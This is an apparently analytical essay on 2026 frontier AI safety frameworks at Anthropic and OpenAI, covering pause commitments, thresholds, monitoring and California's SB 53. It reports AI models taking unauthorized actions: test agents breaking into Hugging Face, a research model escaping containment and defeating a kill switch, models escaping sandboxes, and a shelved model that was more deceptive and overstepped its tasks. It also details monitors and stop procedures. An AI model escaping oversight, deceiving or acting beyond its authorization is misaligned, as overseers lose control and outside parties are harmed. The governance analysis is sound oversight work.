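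Anthropic kept its ASL-3 protections, an anonymous channel for staff to report violations, and a yearly outside check on whether it followed its own procedures. It added a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which is a public list of safety goals that it does not treat as hard commitments. It also added Risk Reports every three to six months, which explain why it decided to go ahead and also cover some models that it uses only internally.

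Anthropic also reversed its escape clause. The old policy started with strong safeguards, which the company could weaken if rivals fell short. The new one starts with weaker safeguards, which the company will strengthen if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. The two rules may lead to much the same behavior when everyone knows what the rivals are doing, but Karnofsky points out that Anthropic can rarely be sure of a competitor's safeguards. When it is unsure, it now keeps the weaker safeguards, whereas the old policy would have kept the strong ones.

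The two research levels became a single threshold, which Anthropic had to clarify in April because readers could not tell whether it meant doubling the pace of AI progress or doubling researchers' productivity. It meant the pace. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on July 8, gives the definition in full. The company will consider the threshold met in either of two situations:

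- Its models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost.
- It observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at double the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and at double the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. It must be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even faster progress.

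Doubling the rate means fitting two years of progress into one. If developers normally triple their computing power each year and also make their methods three times as efficient, they make a ninefold gain. At twice that rate, the gain in one year would be 81-fold (9 × 9), not 18-fold. Doubling the number of researchers would not necessarily achieve this.

Anthropic issued nine versions of the policy in less than three years. The main changes up to version 3.3 were as follows.

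| Version | In effect from | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 19, 2023 | Safety levels, with a pause if safeguards were not ready |
| 2.0 | October 15, 2024 | Less frequent tests and a broader escape clause |
| 2.1 | March 31, 2025 | Two levels for automated AI research, and a new threshold for weapons development by states |
| 2.2 | May 14, 2025 | More insiders excluded from the ASL-3 security standard |
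| 3.0 | February 24, 2026 | No commitment to pause; roadmaps and Risk Reports added |
| 3.1 | April 2, 2026 | Clearer research threshold, and a statement that Anthropic remains free to pause |
| 3.2 | April 29, 2026 | New powers over outside reviews for a trust that helps govern the company |
| 3.3 | May 26, 2026 | Revised threshold for new chemical and biological weapons |

### Karnofsky's case for dropping the promise

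Karnofsky led the rewrite after pushing for it for about a year. Some critics pointed out that he has a financial interest in Anthropic through his marriage to its president, Daniela Amodei. His arguments still deserve attention because he helped create the policy he was dismantling.

Karnofsky argues that the original plan assumed a model would visibly become dangerous at some moment, early enough to prevent harm but late enough to convince governments. Anthropic's experience assessing biological weapons risk suggested instead a long period in which a company can no longer show that the risk is low but can't show that it is high. A company that stopped as soon as this period began would have little evidence to persuade others to stop. Karnofsky expected that it would look alarmist and that some rivals would treat its pause as an opportunity.

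Karnofsky also describes pressure on the people who judged the models. They knew that declaring one of the higher thresholds crossed could badly damage the company, because the policy would then require it to pause or slow down unilaterally. He doesn't think they made unreasonable calls, but says he felt enormous pressure to find that the models lacked the relevant abilities or that the safeguards were on track. American presidents had a similar reason to keep certifying that Pakistan had no bomb.

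Finally, no company could reach the higher safeguards by itself. Anthropic's leaders thought its models had a reasonable chance of crossing the higher thresholds within two years. The old policy implied that Anthropic would then need security against state-backed attackers. Karnofsky thought this would take a pause of perhaps years, or an effort so large that it amounted to a pause. Anthropic cites a report by the research institute RAND that calls the most demanding standard, meant to stop the best-equipped spy agencies, "currently not possible".

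Karnofsky says that staff facing goals like these could either gamble on long shots or make gradual improvements and hope not to reach the threshold. He prefers ambitious but achievable goals, and gives the example of a runner who finishes five kilometers faster by aiming for a personal best than by aiming for the world record. Strotz's consistent planner similarly chooses the best plan among those the planner will actually follow.

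Anthropic could have left the promise in place and used the escape clause when the time came. Karnofsky thought that would teach other developers that they could scrap a commitment without alarming anyone once it became inconvenient. He also thought it would confuse staff to have one plan for their daily work and another in the official policy.

### A promise its maker can edit

Oliver Habryka, who heads the nonprofit Lightcone Infrastructure, replied that the policy had never really specified when Anthropic would pause. He argued that Anthropic would pause only if its leaders thought it was a good idea, because otherwise they would change the policy. In his view, a company that can rewrite its promise at any time has only described its current intentions, and should have told people so.

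Anthropic employees had told him the opposite more than a dozen times. They said the policy bound the company in advance, and that he should hold them to it. Karnofsky agrees that this impression was easy to get and that Anthropic was responsible for it, though he notes the company always had the right to revise the policy.

Other critics did not accept that removing the promise was an ordinary improvement to a first draft. They had expected Anthropic to adjust its thresholds and safeguards, but considered the pause the core of the policy and said people had relied on it when choosing careers. Karnofsky answered that he had seen few specifics about who had promised what to whom.

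Habryka is right that the policy did not bind Anthropic. Schelling's point about promises to oneself applies almost directly, since the company could release itself. Karnofsky replied that a year of work hardly amounts to being able to revise the policy at any time. Changing it did take effort, but the effort was internal. Anthropic needed nobody else's consent, and the new version took effect the day the company announced it, whereas a stock exchange that wants to change its circuit breaker must persuade a regulator and wait.

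Williams and Freund, the GovAI researchers, were rather critical at first but became more positive. They had already thought it unlikely that Anthropic would pause, and they agree that one company's restraint may achieve little if others carry on. They prefer an honest change to a promise that Anthropic would not have kept. They think that if Anthropic had left the promise in place and then used the escape clause, it would have been tempted to argue that its models added little to the risk, even when they added a lot.

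They still see losses. Under the old promise, releasing a model without adequate safeguards would have done more damage to Anthropic's reputation, and a pause would have been a credible warning to governments. If Anthropic judged the danger unacceptable in a Risk Report and then justified going ahead, the report would not attract the same attention. Anthropic also sets its own goals, grades its own progress and decides what to redact. Williams and Freund suggest easy promises that it could have made whatever its rivals did, such as a minimum number of staff working on its safety goals, or board approval before it releases models above a certain level of ability.

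### The research threshold in 2026

Karnofsky expected honesty to be easier once a bad finding no longer forced a drastic response. The first two Risk Reports provide limited evidence for this. In the February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic had not adequately supported this conclusion.

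In the public version of its August report, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its progress, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, which METR's staff could read, the company's central estimate was just under two, and it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97 and concluded that the public version understated the acceleration.

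METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the models it had on July 15 was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), most of the researchers involved at both organizations leaned toward thinking they had not. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far too small to matter for safety. But the public could not learn how close Anthropic was to the threshold, and since the private report was franker, the staff who wrote it had evidently not persuaded themselves that there was nothing to worry about.

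METR also made its own estimate after its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and conducted about fifteen interviews. METR used Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark results into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports the main figures.

| METR's measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Improvement since October 2025, compared with March 2024 to October 2025 | 1.9 times as fast |
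| 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range under other reasonable methods | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Estimate when METR included models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| Share of the acceleration due to AI | Perhaps 80%, a judgment METR calls very uncertain |

These figures don't quite measure the policy's threshold, because Anthropic has to compare its progress with a baseline that excludes significant help from AI. They do show how hard it is to apply a threshold of two, since two is well inside both the confidence interval and the range of results from different methods. Clinical trial statisticians would have decided before the data arrived how sure they needed to be, but Anthropic's definition leaves its staff to decide how much evidence counts as observing or expecting a doubling.

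Outsiders cannot easily check the answer, either. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. That concern is reasonable if the danger is that AI will advance too fast, but the redactions leave the public dependent on Anthropic and one evaluator.

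On November 10, five days after METR published its assessment, Anthropic declared the threshold met in an amendment to its prospectus, the document a company gives investors before it sells shares to the public. It based this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall pace, rather than on current models. A day earlier, it had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to have met the threshold by itself. In the first version of the prospectus, dated October 26, Anthropic had warned that it might not notice a large acceleration until afterwards. On November 2 it added that this had already happened, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

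Anthropic was unusually cautious in declaring a threshold crossed based on a forecast. Waiting for proof would have meant acting late, because benchmark results arrive after the research that produced them. The declaration supports Karnofsky's argument, since Anthropic would have had a strong reason to avoid making it if doing so had required a pause. But securities law may also have encouraged the disclosure, because investors can sue a company that leaves important facts out of a prospectus. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

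### What meeting the threshold required

Anthropic said it was still "evaluating the implications". Once the threshold is met, its policy requires it to pursue ambitious security research, keep comprehensive records of its AI development and have AI systems search them for signs of trouble, systematically check how its models behave, and improve its internal efforts to break its own safeguards. It must also publish Risk Reports on all this and have at least one independent outsider review them. These steps may well be useful, but none of them requires Anthropic to stop anything. Anthropic had also launched the security projects by April, seven months before it said the threshold was met.

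The new threshold is close to the old AI R&D-5, the level at which Karnofsky said the previous policy would have required Anthropic to pause or slow down. Anthropic had reversed that response in February, nine months before the tripwire fired. The old version might not have stopped Anthropic either, because the company could probably have used the 2024 escape clause. But it would then have had to explain openly that it was lowering its safeguards because of a competitor, and press the government to act.

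The changes to the policy since February have not made another rewrite much harder. Version 3.2 improved the evidence by giving Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to keep the company to its public mission, the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. However, the founders and employees can together overrule the trust, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Mowshowitz also reads the prospectus as saying that automating AI research is Anthropic's core business plan and that the company will lose to its rivals without it. The threshold therefore measures something the company is trying to achieve.

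### Slowing down without a rule

In 2026, Anthropic paused some training of unreleased models for several weeks after incidents, reported in July, in which its models took unauthorized actions during security tests (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). No capability threshold required the pause. OpenAI had already disclosed a pause of its own. Anthropic's pause covered higher-risk reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Anthropic used the time to install live monitoring and strengthen the closed environments in which its models train.

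It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and set conditions that each team had to meet before returning. By September most of the training had resumed, but some high-risk parts were still waiting for a manual review or better monitoring. Once the company wanted conditions for resuming work, it apparently worked them out quickly.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed the larger delay on November 30 in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data, by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted to improve the security of the model's weights and the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls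 for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company would extend the delay if necessary. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that it had also paused the general release of new advanced models.

Amodei described the delay as a new decision. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage in which he says the company had "recently decided" to demand a higher standard of alignment and security than it was meeting. No incident prompted the delay, and no published threshold had been crossed. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He still considers a full stop infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

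When he defended the rewrite, Karnofsky predicted that no leading AI company would pause or slow down significantly on its own because of such a policy. The delay doesn't contradict him, since the policy did not require it, but it does weaken the idea that competition prevents a company from stopping alone. Mowshowitz had concluded from the prospectus in October that Anthropic would slow down only together with the rest of the industry, but a month later it was slowing down by itself, at least briefly.

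Anthropic could probably have kept a promise to pause for a shorter, fixed period. Karnofsky objected to an open-ended pause that might last for years. By his own standard, a rule that postponed the next model by six weeks whenever the company met its research threshold would have been ambitious but achievable. Representative Leach used similar reasoning when he proposed a partial cut in aid to Pakistan.

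A written rule would also have made the delay easier to judge. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had finished pretraining some models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another thought an employee would expose a sham, which is plausible but depends on that person taking a risk. If Anthropic had published beforehand what it would stop and for how long, an evaluator could have checked the company's computing records against the rule.

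In the same essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic will wait 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier of capabilities" before using it for research meant to make future models more capable. This rule is closer to a tripwire. He called it an experiment and a small first step toward a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and he also wants legislation for such a limit. The wait could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026).

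In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) says he thinks a two-week wait is far too short. He compares Anthropic to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 kilometers an hour to 85. He supposes that six more generations of models would separate the start of runaway self-improvement from dangerous levels of ability, which he considers optimistic. Six waits would add only 12 weeks, and might add even less because researchers could keep using the previous model during each wait.

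The 14-day wait has the features that made circuit breakers easy to obey. It is short, it ends on a known date, and nobody has to certify that the danger has passed. But an outside company calculates the stock index that triggers a circuit breaker, while Anthropic itself decides whether one of its models advances the frontier and so triggers the wait. Anthropic could remove much of that discretion by naming in advance a benchmark score above which the wait begins.

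## OpenAI's Critical threshold and its training pauses of 2026

After Anthropic dropped its pause commitment in February 2026, OpenAI still had a written rule for halting development. Its Preparedness Framework requires it to halt development when a model reaches the highest danger level, called Critical, until it has worked out suitable safeguards. In August 2026 OpenAI concluded that a new model, Astra, might have reached that level. It paused part of its work, announced it would revise the framework, and 25 days later judged Astra safe enough to release. In September it paused training again after another model got past its security, and it held back Astra's successor because of poor results in alignment tests.

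### What the framework requires

OpenAI first published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and revised it in April 2025. The revised *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of ability: biology and chemistry, cyberattack, and AI research that speeds up AI development. It aims to prevent severe harm, which OpenAI defines as killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or causing economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. A model reaches the High threshold if it significantly increases an existing risk of such harm, and the Critical threshold if it creates a new kind of threat "with no ready precedent".

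| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| What the model can do | Automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automate finding and exploiting useful security flaws | Find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack given only a general goal |
| During development | Security controls, plus safeguards against misalignment before large-scale use inside OpenAI | "Halt further development" until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard |
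| Before release | Safeguards against misuse | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, which OpenAI must also have during development |

The condition for ending the halt is weak, because OpenAI only has to specify the safeguards. A company can write a standard in days, even if meeting it takes months. The requirement to "sufficiently minimize" the risk is stricter, but OpenAI gave no figure, so somebody has to judge what is sufficient.

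That job belongs to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI's own leaders that also decides whether a model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI chooses in advance which scores on its automated tests suggest a crossing, but the group weighs them with all the other evidence, so reaching one does not automatically count as a crossing. The group then makes a recommendation, which the company's top leadership can reject. A committee of the board oversees these decisions.

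The timing of the tests was another weakness. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, a summary of the 2023 version, says OpenAI was to test for dangerous abilities at least every time the effective computing power used in training doubled. The 2025 version calls for tests before deployment, or earlier if OpenAI's forecasts justify it. Yet a Critical model needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

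In April 2025, OpenAI had no Critical models and wrote that it expected to update the framework before it had one. In effect it postponed the hardest part of the drafting, as Anthropic had done with its higher safety levels. That risked leaving OpenAI to write the standard while a valuable model depended on it.

The framework also has an escape clause. If a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own. It must first rigorously confirm the facts and find that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the rival. These conditions are stricter in some ways than those Anthropic adopted in 2024, which did not require it to remain safer than its competitor. However, the advisory group may also consider the risk that other companies' models already pose when it decides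 whether safeguards are sufficient, and OpenAI does not have to announce this publicly. OpenAI did not invoke the escape clause when it announced its decisions about Astra.

### An early argument over wording

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of leaving out safeguards against misalignment that its framework required. OpenAI replied that the framework required them only for models that also had long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. It did not think GPT-5.3-Codex had this ability, and it called the framework's wording ambiguous.

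The critics had the better reading, because the framework plainly requires the safeguards for High cyber models before large-scale internal use, with no condition about autonomy. OpenAI relied on the accompanying description of the risk, which concerns models that could get around the company's own technical controls "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. This argument has some logic, because a safeguard is unnecessary if the danger it addresses cannot arise. But a company that wants such an exception should write it into the rule before it has a model that needs it. Outsiders also have trouble checking compliance, because the requirement depends on how OpenAI's own staff use the model.

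### The Hugging Face break-in and Astra

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for cyberattack ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI rated High in cybersecurity, and on an unreleased model that OpenAI has since deactivated. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI did not learn of the break-in until a week later. California has since sued OpenAI over the attack.

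*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that chief scientist Jakub Pachocki said OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped because it had underestimated what the model could do. After later tests, OpenAI said the safeguards on its released products would probably have prevented the attack. Its research environment was apparently less well protected than those products, even though staff run models there that have not finished their safety training.

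Once OpenAI knew, it quickly stopped running its most advanced models on research computers wherever the models could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then examined each type of work to decide whether that work could resume.

The Critical threshold became relevant on the night of August 6 because of Astra's strong results on internal tests of programming and cyberattack ability, though Astra had played no part in the break-in. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published the next day, announced that the company "cannot rule out" that the model had reached the Critical level. Anthropic had used the same standard of evidence when it switched on its ASL-3 safeguards, and in both cases the standard avoided a long wait for proof.

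| 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| August 7 | Announced that Astra might be Critical, and paused Astra work that did not meet new security controls |
| August 18 | Disclosed a two-week pause in some training, kept its largest planned run on hold, and said it would revise the framework |
| August 28 | Restarted the large run |
| September 1 | Designated Astra as Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release |

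Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) called this perhaps the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of its cyber abilities. The two-week pause covered reinforcement learning on the latest models OpenAI intended to release. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reported that the company also moved resources to safety.

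By September 1, OpenAI had stronger evidence of what Astra could do, which it described in *Path to Astra* (2026). The model got a perfect score on a test of exploiting known security flaws. Those flaws might have been in its training data, so OpenAI built another test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. Experts also watched it break into a well-defended browser and operating system.

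The case for releasing Astra anyway depended largely on how the model behaved. In tests where users tried to trick it into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also had further filters in case the model complied. In another test, modeled on the July break-in, the company gave each model extremely hard tasks and an opportunity to attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted an attack 56% of the time, and Astra never did.

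These are large improvements, but OpenAI designed the tests, ran them and decided what result was good enough. A model may also behave well because it recognizes a test. OpenAI also limited access to Astra's most advanced cyber abilities, at first to a small group of testers.

### Did OpenAI follow its own rule?

The framework required OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described the company's August pause on Astra as the slowdown that the framework required, but OpenAI stopped only the work that did not meet its new controls. Some training and testing could continue, while much of the rest remained paused.

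OpenAI could defend this in two ways. Until September 1, it had determined only that Astra might be Critical, not that it was. It had also listed stricter controls on August 7, so it could argue that it had specified the safeguards on the first day and the halt was already over. If that is right, a company can satisfy the strictest sentence in the framework merely by listing safeguards. The separate requirement that safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk during development had more practical effect, since work that lacked them did stop.

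It is also hard to tell how much of the slowdown the threshold caused. OpenAI described the two-week pause as a response to the Hugging Face break-in, and the company would probably have needed to repair its research environment even if Astra had scored poorly. The threshold did lead to extra monitoring and tighter security for Astra. Without the threshold, OpenAI might have treated the break-in as a problem with two particular models.

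On August 18 OpenAI wrote that before resuming the largest run, it would use smaller runs to check its safeguards and gather "more evidence of alignment". It did not tie the restart to a date or test score. Ten days later it decided that the training environment met its new requirements. That decision may have been correct, but there was no published standard that people outside the company could use to check it.

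### Rewriting the framework with a model waiting

In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced its plan to revise the framework. It wanted to "evolve" the existing text by combining monitoring, alignment and security across training as well as release. The timing looks suspicious because the company was changing a rule eleven days after finding that the rule might apply.

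The change itself was reasonable, however, because the break-in had exposed a real gap in how OpenAI protected its research. A careful drafter who found that gap in a quiet year would also have wanted to close it. OpenAI was also adding requirements, whereas Anthropic had loosened its security standard in May 2025, days before it had to meet it. OpenAI cleared Astra for release under the old framework's test of sufficient safeguards, so it did not use the planned revision to excuse the model from the existing rule.

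OpenAI had expected to finish the revision before any model became Critical, but Astra was designated Critical first. On September 28, almost four weeks after the designation, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* stated that the company was still "working on a framework to codify these practices". Meanwhile, its requirements were spread across a framework it considered too narrow and a series of announcements, so an employee who wanted to object that a training run broke the rules would have had trouble saying which rules applied.

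### What the safeguards cost

In the new monitoring, small detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token (a word or fragment of a word). They pass anything suspicious to more powerful AI systems, which examine the model's actions and reasoning for signs of unauthorized access, data theft or attempts to defeat safeguards. For models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI requires this monitoring during all reinforcement learning and testing that involves tools. For Astra, the requirement applies whenever the model uses tools.

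OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models, or about 20 extra chips for a group of agents using 100. Constantin calls this "a fifth of the machine", but that overstates the overhead because the 20% applies only to computing that OpenAI monitors. The overhead also varies a lot from one job to another.

The delays may have been a greater burden. OpenAI wrote that the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no total. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported OpenAI's warning that the safeguards could also mistakenly interrupt customers' legitimate tasks, including work unrelated to cybersecurity.

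Still, a safeguard that makes each run more expensive is easier to keep than an indefinite stop, because OpenAI can pay for the safeguard and continue its research. The company will face more pressure to cut back on monitoring if a competitor catches up or a year passes without a serious alert.

### A second pause and a shelved model

On September 20, soon after the restricted training environment was strengthened, an internal research model got out of it. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that the model had gained unauthorized internet access and that OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models as a result. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the company's kill switch also failed. Unlike the reversals in earlier cases, where someone decided not to stop, this was a failure of the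 equipment needed to carry out a decision to stop.

OpenAI rebuilt its training environment before resuming. *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on October 23, describes an "offline world" for training and testing, with several layers of isolation. OpenAI had its strongest models attack these barriers. The models escaped from hardened virtual machines (simulated computers meant to contain whatever runs inside them), found new routes to the internet, and communicated between tasks that were supposed to be isolated from each other.

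Having the strongest available models attack the barriers was a good condition for restarting, and much more demanding than writing a standard on paper. Such testing can reveal holes for engineers to close, but it cannot prove that none remain. This limitation matters most when the next model to be trained is more capable than the ones that tested its environment.

OpenAI also withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to the model it had cleared on September 1. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (Reuters, 2026) reported on September 28 that OpenAI had dropped plans for an October release. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had not met the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and was worse at staying within the tasks it was authorized to do.

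This decision is better evidence of restraint than the August pause. OpenAI expected to sell the model, there had been no public disaster involving it, and competitors could use the delay. *The AI Pause That Should Change the Question* (2026), from the newsletter Moveable Feed, called the decision a "governance test". OpenAI passed it, at least in this instance. It acted because the model behaved badly in tests, not because the model crossed a capability threshold.

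The decision was not ruinous, though, because OpenAI continued to release other models in the same series, including GPT-6.1 Terra in October. In November it released GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026), so its most powerful line of models went only weeks without an upgrade. OpenAI acknowledges in *Managing frontier AI risk*, also from November, that stricter requirements are slowing releases. A longer delay, or one that affected every model, would have been a harder test.

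### Who can stop a training run

On the day news of the shelved model appeared, OpenAI published guidelines for a new internal process. Before starting or continuing a large reinforcement learning run, a team should write a structured argument for why the run is safe. Industries such as aviation and nuclear power call this a safety case. OpenAI concedes that it cannot yet make its arguments as rigorous as those industries do.

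卜 describes the process in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. The argument must cover the model's training, the barriers around it and the monitoring. Another employee then looks for weaknesses and writes a dissenting report with an independent estimate of the risk, to which the training team must respond. The documents go to several senior reviewers, including the head or vice president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, any one of whom can veto the run. If a problem later emerges that could invalidate the argument, such as a new security flaw, OpenAI should have a procedure ready for pausing every affected run.

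Other rules can stop a run that is already under way. In August, OpenAI introduced a rule for alerts about a likely breach of a critical security boundary. Safety, security and research staff get an urgent message and are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. The September guidelines add an automatic suspension if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert within a set time.

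In November OpenAI introduced Control Room, a system for tracking and stopping AI workloads, according to OpenAI's *Safety* news page. Later that month, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reported that OpenAI could stop model output in research work within 35 seconds of an instruction. Work also stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet.

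| Stop | What triggers it | Who can keep the work going |
|---|---|---|
| Preparedness Framework | The advisory group finds the safeguards insufficient | OpenAI's leadership, by rejecting the recommendation |
| Review of the safety argument | A veto by any senior reviewer | Nobody else on the review panel |
| 30-minute rule | An urgent alert that staff cannot explain | The staff on call, by judging it a false alarm |
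| Automatic suspension | An urgent alert that nobody acknowledges in time | Whoever acknowledges the alert |
| Stop within 35 seconds | An instruction to stop | Whoever could give the instruction but does not |
| Internet detection | Monitoring finds that a model is online | Nobody, until someone approves a restart |

Under the framework, leaders can overrule the people who advise caution. With the veto, a team that wants to go ahead must now convince every reviewer, so one skeptical safety chief can stop it. *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2023 version, had already argued that each of four groups should have both a veto and an emergency halt button.

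The reviewers are all executives of the company whose model they are judging. OpenAI can replace them, and it expects to keep revising the guidelines. A veto protects much better against a hurried majority than against a chief executive determined to proceed. The board's Safety and Security Committee should have access to the safety arguments, and auditors should have enough access to check them, but this access does not let anyone outside management stop a training run.

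The guidelines also try to change executives' incentives. 凤凰网's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026) reports that performance reviews should hold leaders responsible for a training run accountable for the safety argument and for the response to any incident. This resembles Strotz's penalty for a future self. To work, the penalty would have to outweigh what these leaders gain from finishing a model on time, but it comes only at the next review, so present bias leads them to discount it beforehand.

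The automatic suspension addresses a different weakness: people may ignore an alert or be asleep when it arrives. As under the Pressler Amendment, the protective step happens if no one responds. But acknowledging an alert takes almost no effort and does not mean that anyone has understood it. Under the August rule, staff who have seen an alert but cannot explain it are therefore supposed to pause the run. That rule still depends on tired engineers being willing to interrupt an expensive run when they are only fairly sure that nothing is wrong.

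Delay is also a problem. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting something, and staff then have another 30 minutes to investigate. A model could therefore keep running for an hour before anyone gives the order to stop it, although the stop itself takes only 35 seconds. For suspected breaches of a critical boundary, OpenAI could pause first and investigate afterwards. A false alarm would then interrupt work for at most half an hour, about as long as the Korean stock exchange halts trading after a sharp fall.

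The internet rule already works that way. Training is supposed to happen offline, so a connection is a clear signal, and nobody has to weigh the model's commercial value before the work stops. OpenAI could still undo the stop when it decides whether to resume training. It could make that harder by requiring a written explanation of how the model got online and letting any senior reviewer veto the restart, as each can already veto starting.

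## AI thresholds enforced by laws and government orders

Executives at Anthropic and OpenAI can rewrite most of the rules that are supposed to stop them. Since January 2026, a California law has exposed large AI developers to fines for breaking their own safety frameworks, but it lets them change the frameworks whenever they like. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for almost three weeks, without any published threshold. Three proposals in Congress would let the government block dangerous models.

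### What California makes binding

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) requires these developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. The framework must describe the developer's capability thresholds and safeguards, and how the developer reviews them before releasing a model or using it extensively internally. If a developer violates its framework, the state's attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation.

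The law sets no capability threshold of its own and does not require developers to promise to stop. A developer that makes a "material modification" to its framework must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days, but it doesn't need anyone's approval. DLA Piper (2025) points out that the law doesn't define "material modification".

California enforces whatever a developer's framework currently requires, not what the developer originally promised. For example, a framework might require the developer to stop training any model that passes a certain test. If a model passes on Monday and the developer keeps training it, the developer breaks the law. If the developer stops on Monday, deletes the requirement on Tuesday and then resumes, it only has to explain the change to the public. A court might decide that the old text binds the developer until it publishes the new one, but the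 developer can publish the same day.

In February 2026, less than two months after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic deleted its promise to pause and published its reasons. The law requires nothing more of a company that drops such a commitment.

The law does make some reversals harder. A company can no longer lawfully waive its own rule or end a stop early in secret. If it wants to keep going, it has to rewrite the rule in public. It also may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, although statements made reasonably and in good faith are exempt.

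A company could use SB 53 to bind itself. Its framework could say that any change that weakens it, including removal of this rule, takes effect only 90 days after the change is published. Weakening the framework sooner would then violate it and therefore the law. The attorney general would act as the third party in Schelling's bet. The fine is probably too small to make this work by itself, since $1 million is at most 0.2% of a covered company's annual revenue.

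Supporters of SB 53 see it as a way to gather evidence. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argues that acting too early could entrench bad rules, while waiting could leave people exposed to serious risks. It calls the law a "critical first step" that will inform later policy. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also considers mandatory transparency the right place to start, because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. This is a good argument for making companies publish their frameworks, but the effect of requiring companies to follow them depends on what the companies wrote.

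### Few firm promises to enforce

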